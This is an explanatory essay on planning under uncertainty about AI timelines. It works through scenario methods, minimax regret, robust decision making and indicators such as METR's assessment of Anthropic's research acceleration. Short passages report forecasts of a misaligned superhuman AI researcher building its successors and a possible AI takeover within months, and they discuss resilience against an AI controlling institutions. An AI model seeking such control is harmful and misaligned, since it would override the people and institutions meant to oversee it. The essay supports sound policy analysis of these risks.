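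The rules for discarding combinations are assumptions too. The team ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough. Yet governments could start a race because they wrongly expect automated research to arrive soon. With nine yes-or-no questions, ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The team also dropped worlds in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, because it found misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those worlds unlikely. The number of bad outcomes in the set therefore does not show how likely they are.

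Comparing scenario sets from different organisations is of limited help because the sets are not fully independent. The OECD paper's lead authors, Hobbs and Docherty, also advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland. GO-Science cites the OECD paper.

Dewar's method is a partial remedy. He complains that ready-made scenarios are often well researched but hard to relate to an organisation's own problems. Planners can instead start from the plan's load-bearing assumptions and write, for each one, a scenario in which it fails, so that every scenario is relevant to the plan. The labour ministry, for instance, would write one in which AI matches human experts in 2028 but firms dismiss almost nobody until 2034. This still depends on someone noticing the assumption, so it also helps to list everything that stays the same in all the scenarios and ask what would happen if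 it changed.

### Evidence that scenario planning works

Researchers have mostly tested how scenario planning affects people's thinking during an exercise, and much less whether their later decisions turn out well. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. That is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but a wider range is not always more accurate. In an experiment by Meissner and Wulf (2013), *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded and improved the measured quality of their decisions, though these were exercise decisions with no real outcomes to check. Tetlock, however, found that open-minded experts' judgments became less coherent after they considered more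 scenarios.

Evidence from real organisations is mostly about whether they use scenarios. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of scenarios and regularly ask for it. This shows that officials find scenarios helpful, though they might also like an exercise that changed nothing. Avin argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that such tools cannot reliably predict the future of AI, but can reduce surprise and give people a common language for discussing it.

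Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises his method has prevented. In 1993, he and his colleagues proposed judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, a test that theirs had passed within the Army. They explained that a stricter test is difficult because following one plan over the years proves little without a competing plan to compare it with, and organisations rarely pay for two.

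## Choosing actions when the pace is unknown

Scenarios can show where each plan fails, but they seldom settle the choice, because the plan that does best under slow progress rarely does best under fast progress. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this as the normal situation. The rare cases in which one action is best in every scenario need little analysis. In all other cases, planners need a rule for weighing a good result in one scenario against a bad result in another.

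### Three rules applied to one decision

Suppose an agency defends public computer systems, such as tax records and hospital networks, against intrusions run by AI agents. It is considering three plans. The emergency plan spends the whole budget on guarding the existing systems within months. The slow rebuild replaces them over several years with systems that are much harder to break into. The mixed plan guards the most important systems now and rebuilds the rest more gradually. The agency scores how well each plan would protect the public under slow, trend and fast AI progress. The figures are invented, and the regrets in brackets are explained below.

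| Plan | Slow | Trend | Fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 40 (50) | 60 (5) | 80 (0) | 50 |
| Slow rebuild | 90 (0) | 50 (15) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Mixed | 70 (20) | 65 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |

The standard rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value. For each plan, the agency multiplies the payoff in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. If it gives slow progress a probability of 35%, trend progress 30% and fast progress 35%, the mixed plan is worth 0.35 × 70 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.35 × 60 = 65 points. The emergency plan is worth 60 and the slow rebuild 50.

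Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. If progress is slow, the emergency plan scores 40 when the rebuild would have scored 90, so its regret is 50. The agency finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which that figure is smallest. In symbols, the maximum regret of plan c is

R(c) = maxₛ [ max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

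where w(c, s) is the payoff of plan c in scenario s, and d runs over all the available plans. The mixed plan wins with 20.

A more pessimistic rule, maximin, selects the plan with the best worst payoff. It also favours the mixed plan here, whose worst payoff is 60, compared with 40 and 10 for the other plans. The two rules differ when some scenario is terrible under every plan. Maximin then ranks plans by their payoffs in that scenario, while minimax regret excludes losses that no plan could have avoided.

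Satisficing means setting a standard and accepting any option that meets it. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain in *Tough enough?* that the economist Herbert Simon proposed it as a way to end a search. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer above a chosen price instead of waiting for the best one. Planners under deep uncertainty also use it to compare plans they already have. If the agency requires at least 55 points in every scenario, only the mixed plan passes. If it requires 40, the emergency plan passes too, and the rule doesn't choose between them. If it requires 75, no plan passes and the agency has to design a better one or lower its standard.

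### From a date to a dividing line

The mixed plan's advantage in expected value depends on the probabilities, so the agency should check how far they can change before another plan wins. Hold the trend case at 30% and let p be the chance of fast progress, which leaves 70% − p for slow progress. The expected values are then:

- Emergency plan: 46 + 40p
- Slow rebuild: 78 − 80p
- Mixed plan: 68.5 − 10p

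The slow rebuild has the highest expected value when p is below 9.5/70, or about 14%. The mixed plan has the highest expected value when p is between that and 22.5/50, or 45%, and the emergency plan does when p is above 45%.

The agency had probably begun by asking when AI agents would be able to break into its systems unaided. It can now ask which side of each line its estimate of the chance of fast progress falls on, which takes much less precision. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 40% should choose the same plan because no line falls between their estimates, but officials at 40% and 60% should choose different plans. The AI experts (20%) and generalists (8%) in Bengio and colleagues' pilot study would also fall on opposite sides of the lower line, if the agency used their estimates for its fast case.

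Choosing the wrong plan loses little expected value when the chance of fast progress is close to the threshold where the best plan changes. An agency that stays with the mixed plan loses 2.5 points of expected value if the true chance is 50%, and 12.5 points if it is 70%.

These thresholds change when the other inputs change. If the trend case has a 50% chance instead of 30%, the mixed plan is best when the chance of the fast case is between about 4% and 35%. If the emergency plan would score 90 under fast progress instead of 80, the upper threshold falls from 45% to 38%. An agency may therefore learn more from carefully testing how well its emergency measures work than from another forecast of AI progress.

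### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve many more than three futures. The harm from AI-run intrusions depends on how fast agents improve, what they cost to run, how quickly software makers repair faults and how many skilled staff the agency can hire. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such problems around the year 2000. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) presents the method as a way to use computers to make better decisions without better predictions. The method adds large numbers of simulations to scenarios and assumption-based planning.

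An early application shows the steps. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how they went about it:

1. **Build a model.** Simulated people and firms decided how to use energy, and their decisions affected the economy and one another's later choices.
2. **List the plans.** These were a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two.
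3. **Set a range for each unknown.** Some inputs had a firm value, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industry. Others had only a plausible range, such as the effect of energy costs on growth.
4. **Generate many futures.** There were too many combinations to run them all, so a search program chose 1,611 to represent the rest.
5. **Find the conditions in which each plan fails.** Robalino and Lempert identified the five unknowns that mattered most, varied them and calculated every plan's regret in each future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people had differing preferences and if the technology also got cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it.
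6. **Look for exceptions and revise.** The 1,611 futures were only a sample, so the last step was to search the full range for cases that broke the conclusion. Analysts can use such cases to design a new plan, and then run the analysis again.

Suppose the defence agency does the same and finds that the mixed plan does well in most of its simulated futures, but tends to fail in those where attacks become very cheap before the rebuild reaches the hospitals. The agency can then schedule the hospitals first and rerun the simulations. This improves the plan without requiring the agency to decide when cheap attacks will arrive. The method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Lempert and colleagues stress that it doesn't pick the best strategy, so people still have to judge those trade-offs.

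RAND has also applied the method to AI. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) simulated thousands of futures to look for policies that support growth without greatly increasing inequality. The model separates automation that displaces human workers from automation that improves processes machines already run. According to RAND's newsletter, the resulting advice is to offer strong incentives for improving automated processes and place moderate limits on displacing workers.

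This advice is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to forecast the pace of AI. But it relies on thousands of runs of one economic model, and a mistake in the model's structure would affect all of them. The policy also requires officials to tell the two kinds of automation apart, and some systems belong to both, such as an AI agent that makes an automated warehouse more efficient and also replaces the person who schedules its deliveries.

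Other economists have applied the same standard without the simulations. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital into several long-term scenarios. They conclude that policies that hold up across these scenarios would be especially valuable. Such policies also have a political advantage, because people may support them even if they never agree on a forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that working with several models at once, and involving the public, can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and citizens.

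### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value is the extra value of being able to choose, or change course, after learning more. Suppose the agency, with its odds of 35%, 30% and 35%, is about to sign a contract for the mixed plan, and the supplier offers a clause that lets it switch direction in a year, when the pace of AI will be clear. Switching late recovers half of the 20 points that the mixed plan loses under either slow or fast progress. The payoffs become 80, 65 and 70, which raises the expected value from 65 to 72. The clause is worth up to seven points, and the agency should refuse it if the price is higher than that.

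Planners can also measure flexibility without probabilities. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed scoring a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it leaves possible, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain. If the agency would accept any of 12 designs for its future network, a ten-year contract that rules out nine of them scores 25%, and a modular system that rules out only three scores 75%. The score is easy to calculate, but it counts every design equally, including those suited to very unlikely futures.

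Another approach is to prepare several plans and choose between them later. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) develops an algorithm for cases where the uncertainty disappears shortly before someone has to act. The algorithm groups the possible situations and finds one policy for each group, keeping the maximum regret as small as possible. In the agency's table, the mixed plan is the best single plan, but the best pair is the emergency plan and the slow rebuild. Choosing the better of those two in each scenario gives 90, 60 and 80, with a maximum regret of 5. Any pair that includes the mixed plan has a maximum regret of 20, so a compromise is most useful to an agency that can prepare only one plan.

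That result assumes that the agency has the resources to prepare both plans and will learn the pace in time. It also leaves out any loss from waiting, which is often significant in practice. If the agency could know the pace before choosing, its expected value would be 0.35 × 90 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.35 × 80 = 79, which is 14 points more than the mixed plan's 65. But suppose that a year's delay leaves its systems exposed and loses 5 points under slow progress, 10 under the trend and 50 under fast progress. The expected value of waiting then falls to about 57, so starting the mixed plan today is better. With the other two losses unchanged, waiting is better only if the loss under fast progress is below about 26 points.

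Waiting therefore makes most sense when good evidence will come soon and little can go wrong in the meantime. For advanced AI, the decisive evidence may come only when the event happens. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments have the staff and resources to act early and expand their response, with rules that adapt quickly to changing conditions. Training a group of inspectors costs far less than banning a product, and it lets a government impose a ban sooner if it later decides it needs one.

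### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to everyone trying to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. He forecasts "transformative AI", roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate, from earlier in 2026, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Well-informed people from several fields disagree widely, so he thinks a narrow range would require too much confidence that one's peers are wrong.

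Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more about early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He is less sure that specialists in AI risk should do more. They already prepare heavily for early arrival, and some may be betting on it rather than hedging against it.

Ord argues that plans should allow for advanced AI arriving later, when the world would be different. By 2035, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans that depend on today's officials and companies would lose much of their value. Ord also advises against statements that would discredit the people who made them if nothing dramatic happened for years.

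Slow projects can also be very valuable if they have time to take effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, counting writing, publishing and finding readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. As examples of slow work that succeeded, he gives his own book *The Precipice* and the field of AI governance, which hardly existed ten years ago. He chose successes, however, and many new fields and books fail for reasons that have little to do with AI.

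The calculation also depends on the forecast. Someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years should halve the value of the book, and someone who expects it in 2027 has little reason to start writing.

Ord addresses his conclusion mainly to funders, career advisers and others who influence what a whole community does. A community can write books and run emergency programmes at the same time, which one person can't easily do. Spreading out also helps because the first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few to join a crowded one. Somebody can therefore specialise in preparing for late arrival without thinking it the most likely outcome, as long as others prepare for early arrival.

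### The case for concentrating on early arrival

A person can accept Ord's wide range of arrival dates for advanced AI and still think most people should prepare for the early ones. If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its dangers and little time will remain, so each hour of work now counts for more. Ord agrees that this effect is sometimes larger than the risk that a slow project finishes too late. Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, which leaves more harm to prevent. It is also easier to plan for, because the companies, technology and officials involved would mostly be today's.

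Another argument for preparing for early arrival is that this work keeps more of its value if the forecast is wrong. A method for supervising AI agents that is ready in 2027 may still help in 2035, but a research field that takes until 2035 to mature would be too late to help in 2027.

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the chance of early arrival. Work aimed at late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. Work aimed at early arrival is worth L if AI comes early and r if it comes late. Concentrating on early arrival is better when

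pL + (1 − p)r > 1 − p

If p is 20%, L has to be more than 4 when the early work would be useless later, and more than 2 when it would keep half its value. If p is 50%, an L of just over 1 is enough even when the early work would be useless later. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about L or r.

The value of r could even be negative. A company might argue that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so responsible developers should stay at the front of the race. Its efforts might then speed up the race. Short timelines are also a problem for much safety research, because a three-year project can't help if the danger arrives in one year. This strengthens the case for slowing AI development.

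### The call to act on 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and called for companies to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to give such a system the right aims, and that a company that used a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position. They also expect that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems could potentially take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

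A pause can be justified even if 2027 is not the most likely date. Suppose that a pause does one unit of harm, that early arrival without a pause does 20 units, and that a pause has an even chance of preventing early arrival. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 10%. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Someone who thinks a pause would mostly fail, or would delay many valuable medicines, could oppose it even with a 60% chance of arrival in 2027.

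Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in less than three months, and it may change again, which is a reason to avoid commitments that nobody can undo. A ministry that closed all its long-term programmes in November could not quickly rebuild them if the forecast changed back. A pause with an end date is easier to reverse, but not fully reversible, because a rival that refuses to join could gain a lasting lead.

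### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offered a different basis for action in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as Lifland and colleagues' forecast. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove all such limits. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

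Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are an obstacle, but want to ask next whether drug testing could be faster, for instance through computer simulation, and which institutions would need to change.

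They favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems safe is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. For the invented agency, resilience would mean tested backups and hospitals that can work on paper for a week. Such measures help whether AI-run intrusions become common in 2027 or 2034, and they also help against human hackers, so they would tend to do well in a robust decision-making exercise. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, addresses governments that see AI as an international contest, and similarly treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

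Resilience can't protect against every danger. Backups restore a hospital's records after an attack, but they would do little against an AI system that had taken control of the institutions meant to respond. Institutional reform is also slow, so a government that relies on it must either start early or have more time than Lifland and colleagues expect. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that there is more time. They tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. But the test covered only whole research papers, and agents that fail it could still greatly speed up human researchers.

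The two positions differ more in emphasis than in the actions they permit. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and a government that wants a pause can also fund backups. But money and skilled staff are limited, so the government still has to decide which to prioritize.

### When the list decides the answer

Minimax regret ignores how likely each scenario is, so whoever draws up the list of scenarios can reverse the choice by adding one. Suppose an official adds a fourth scenario of extremely fast progress, in which the emergency plan scores 70, the mixed plan 15 and the slow rebuild 0. The mixed plan's maximum regret rises from 20 to 55, while the emergency plan's stays at 50, so the emergency plan now wins. It would win even if everyone agreed that the new scenario had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

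Adding a plan that the agency would reject can also change its choice between two others. In the three original scenarios, the agency could add a plan to disconnect public services from the internet, which scores 10, 20 and 115. Its maximum regret is 80, so the agency would not choose it. But it raises the best possible score under fast progress, which increases the mixed plan's maximum regret to 55, so the agency again chooses the emergency plan.

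Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with a spoiler candidate in an election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, those voters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable avoids the split. Planners can similarly count the forecasts or futures in which each plan is good enough. This works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard, such as keeping every hospital running. Analysts in robust decision making usually define it by regret, which depends on the other plans available, so adding a plan can again change which one wins.

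A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better than regret does. If all three plans would let the hospital network collapse, each has zero regret, even though the outcome is terrible. Regret is still useful because officials will be asked why they didn't choose a better plan, but Mogensen and Thorstad think protection from spoilers matters much more.

### Compromises that are weak everywhere

Satisficing can approve a plan that is worse than another in every scenario. If the agency accepts any plan that scores at least 55 in each one, it could choose a plan that scores 60 under slow progress, 58 under trend progress and 56 under fast progress, even though the mixed plan scores higher in all three. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum requirement, then discarding any plan that another one beats in every scenario.

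Some compromises fail for practical reasons. Half a rebuild may leave the old and new systems connected, so an intruder can enter through the old one. If this cut the mixed plan's scores to 40, 35 and 30, its maximum regret would be 50, no better than the emergency plan's, and its expected value would be far lower. Combining parts of several plans doesn't by itself make a plan robust, so the agency has to test whether each part still works at the size it can afford.

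### Wasted evidence

The most serious objection to ignoring probabilities is that people usually know something about them. If the agency has good reason to put the probability of fast progress at 2%, the slow rebuild has an expected value of 76 and the mixed plan 68. Under minimax regret, the agency would still choose the mixed plan. The philosopher John Broome, discussing climate policy, recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and maximising expected value, even when the evidence is poor.

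Counting the simulated futures in which a plan succeeds also implicitly assigns probabilities, because it treats each future as equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their flexibility score relies on the same assumption. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that robust decision making fully avoids this problem, and add that the method is too new to have a record of helping people make better choices. Defenders of the method can reply that a best guess may be badly wrong, and that a plan tuned to it could then be disastrous.

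Planners can use probabilities for some uncertainties and not for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this when comparing climate policies across 100 differently structured models of the climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain inputs within each model, weighting them by probability. Experts have no agreed probabilities for the models themselves, so it looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

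The agency can also choose a plan using a range of probabilities. Suppose it keeps the trend case at 30% and thinks the evidence supports anything from 20% to 60% for fast progress. The mixed plan is then at most 7.5 points of expected value behind the best plan at each probability, while the emergency plan is up to 12.5 points behind. If the agency moves the range to between 40% and 65% after new evidence, the mixed plan can be 10 points behind and the emergency plan at most 2.5. The agency should then switch from the mixed plan to the emergency plan, even though it still has no single forecast.

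## Which indicators to watch

The agency that defends public computer systems should change its plans once fast AI progress becomes likely enough, so it needs to know which observations should affect its estimate of that likelihood. An indicator is a quantity that planners watch to see which scenario is coming about. Possible indicators range from benchmark records to company revenue, and in November 2026 they implied very different rates of AI improvement.

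### Five tests

An indicator is useful only if its likely readings differ between the scenarios. Suppose the agency gives fast progress a 35% chance, or odds of 35 to 65. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies those odds by how much more likely the new reading is under fast progress than otherwise. If the reading is four times as likely, the odds become 140 to 65 and the chance rises to 68%. An impressive reading that is equally likely either way leaves the chance at 35%.

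A good indicator also changes early enough for the agency to act before the harm occurs. It should be hard to game, since companies train models for well-known benchmarks and choose which of their own figures to publish. It has to stay measurable at the level of capability that matters. METR's earlier task suite, for example, stopped giving reliable time horizons just as agents reached the longer tasks. Finally, its results must reach someone who can act on them. None of the usual indicators meets all five criteria.

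| Indicator | Separates the scenarios? | Moves early? | Hard to game? | Still measurable? | Arrives in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends | Partly | Yes | No | Poorly for the best models | Weeks after release |
| Performance on real work | Yes, for economic effects | Fairly late | Fairly | Yes | Slowly, because experts must grade it |
| Research acceleration inside companies | Best of the six | Yes | Only with outside access | Yes, with wide error | Months late and censored |
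| Cost per task | Partly | Fairly early | Fairly, if buyers measure it | Yes | Quickly |
| Revenue | Weakly | Late | Yes, once audited | Yes | Within months |
| Incidents | Weakly | Late | No, companies can hide them | Yes | Within days or never |

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look any outsider has published at research acceleration inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

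The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes models Anthropic had not released. METR compared how fast scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

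When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was a guess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but members of the team disagreed on some points. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

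As METR explains, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Most of the key evidence is missing, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

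### What an outsider can conclude

The best-supported finding is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2025. The forum writer nostalgebraist finds the same change in the ordinary Epoch index using only released models (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024), so the finding doesn't depend on the redacted evidence.

The size of the change is less certain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test different explanations. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of them, so they add little independent information. The data fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting acceleration, but thinks the unreleased models rule that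 out.

The cause is even harder to establish. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's lower figure for all developers would fit this explanation, because OpenAI's speed-up had already raised the industry's earlier growth rate.

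If Anthropic's scores are rising faster because it caught up on a training method, they should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If they are rising faster because AI is speeding up the research, the line should steepen again as the models get better, unless a shortage of compute or ideas prevents it. Anthropic's next few models will therefore be better evidence about the cause than further analysis of the current ones.

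Davidson argues that if progress sped up without much help from AI, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than he had thought. That would make a later acceleration more likely, once AI supplies the effort.

The public can rely only on METR's account of the redacted part. That account is more credible because METR has criticised Anthropic before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a small and loosely worded staff survey. An outsider can reasonably treat a substantial acceleration as likely and the 80% as an informed opinion. A forecast of job losses should change much less, because AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks.

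### Counting code and experiments

Companies also publish figures on how busy their researchers are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than these figures. Experiments per active researcher hit a record in August, but the newsletter The Rundown AI pointed out that available compute had grown so much that nobody can tell how much of the rise came from agents. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as the amount of work people hand over, not the number of researchers that agents could replace.

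Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that a line of code is still as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

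Staff estimates of productivity gains have a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to swap its AI for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. In METR's survey of technical workers outside the AI companies, respondents put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times and the gain in speed at three times, so the estimates depend heavily on which question is asked. METR (2026) saw tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

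### Benchmark trends against real work

In November, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, and even the two that led its index fell short of the employee standard. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, models in the October round handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the open-ended parts of the same jobs.

The pass rate alone is a poor indicator because it can stay at zero for years while models improve. The share of requirements that a model meets rises earlier, but the pass rate is closer to the economic effect, so it makes sense for planners to record both. Agents also score near the bottom of the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on paid freelance projects. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was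 still below 5% in mid-2026. A rise from 2.5% to just under 5% would be almost a doubling, although HCAMag says the figure barely moved.

OpenAI has measured agents on its researchers' work. In November it published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In the September figures, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

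Naam compares these results with time horizons extrapolated from index scores. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He concludes that people should stop relying on charts of benchmark horizons now that companies have begun to release data from real use.

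Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR's own measurements also support this. The longest 80% horizon METR had reported by May was just over three hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to between six and eight hours by September, far below 26.7 hours.

The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours, about twelve times its 80% horizon. In the earlier example with a 64-minute horizon, the 50% horizon was only four times the 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents evidently fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, as the contrast between 79% and 25% on different kinds of work also suggests.

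### Replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam raises to his own analysis is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, and the comparison with METR's measurements supports this. Another is that he has little data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. A lead could explain only part of the gap, because a 33-fold difference is five doublings, and at 3.6 months per doubling Anthropic would have to be a year and a half ahead to account for all of it.

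The remaining objection, and perhaps the most important, is that people sometimes ask agents for things nobody could deliver, for instance because the data are missing or the idea is wrong, whereas benchmark designers check that their tasks can be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94). This raises the odds of success it needs on possible tasks from 4:1 to 16:1. If the odds halve each time a task doubles in length, the agent's measured 80% horizon falls by a factor of four. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds at only 80%.

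The two kinds of data also define success differently. A benchmark program accepts code that passes its tests, while a researcher wants code that fits the rest of the project. METR (2025) found that an agent's code on real software tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. OpenAI's charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could raise or lower its success rates.

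Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that they gave agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on. If people delegate harder four-hour tasks whenever agents improve, the success rate on four-hour tasks can stay flat while ability rises. This could explain some of the slow growth Naam found between June and October. A company could avoid the problem by rerunning a fixed sample of old requests on every new model.

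These replies weaken Naam's claim about the rate of improvement, which is where the scenarios differ most. But none of them justifies using a benchmark horizon to estimate what agents can do unsupervised in an office.

Epoch AI has built an indicator that avoids some of these difficulties, using the public source code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI took 7,524 changes that human maintainers had accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, and three AI models estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, one contributor's work for a single day would sometimes have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours, and the share of such cases is small but growing. Anyone can repeat the count each month, but it covers only one project, at an AI company, and it measures the output of people and agents together.

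### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial should be the cleanest way to measure how much AI helps, because chance decides which tasks people do with it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks (METR, 2025). Using tools from February to June of that year, they took about 20% longer when they were allowed AI. The result applies to models several generations older than today's, and one participant warned at the time that quoting it even three months later would be a mistake.

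METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up substantially, but that the trial's method is no longer reliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have discouraged others. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measures how much they get done.

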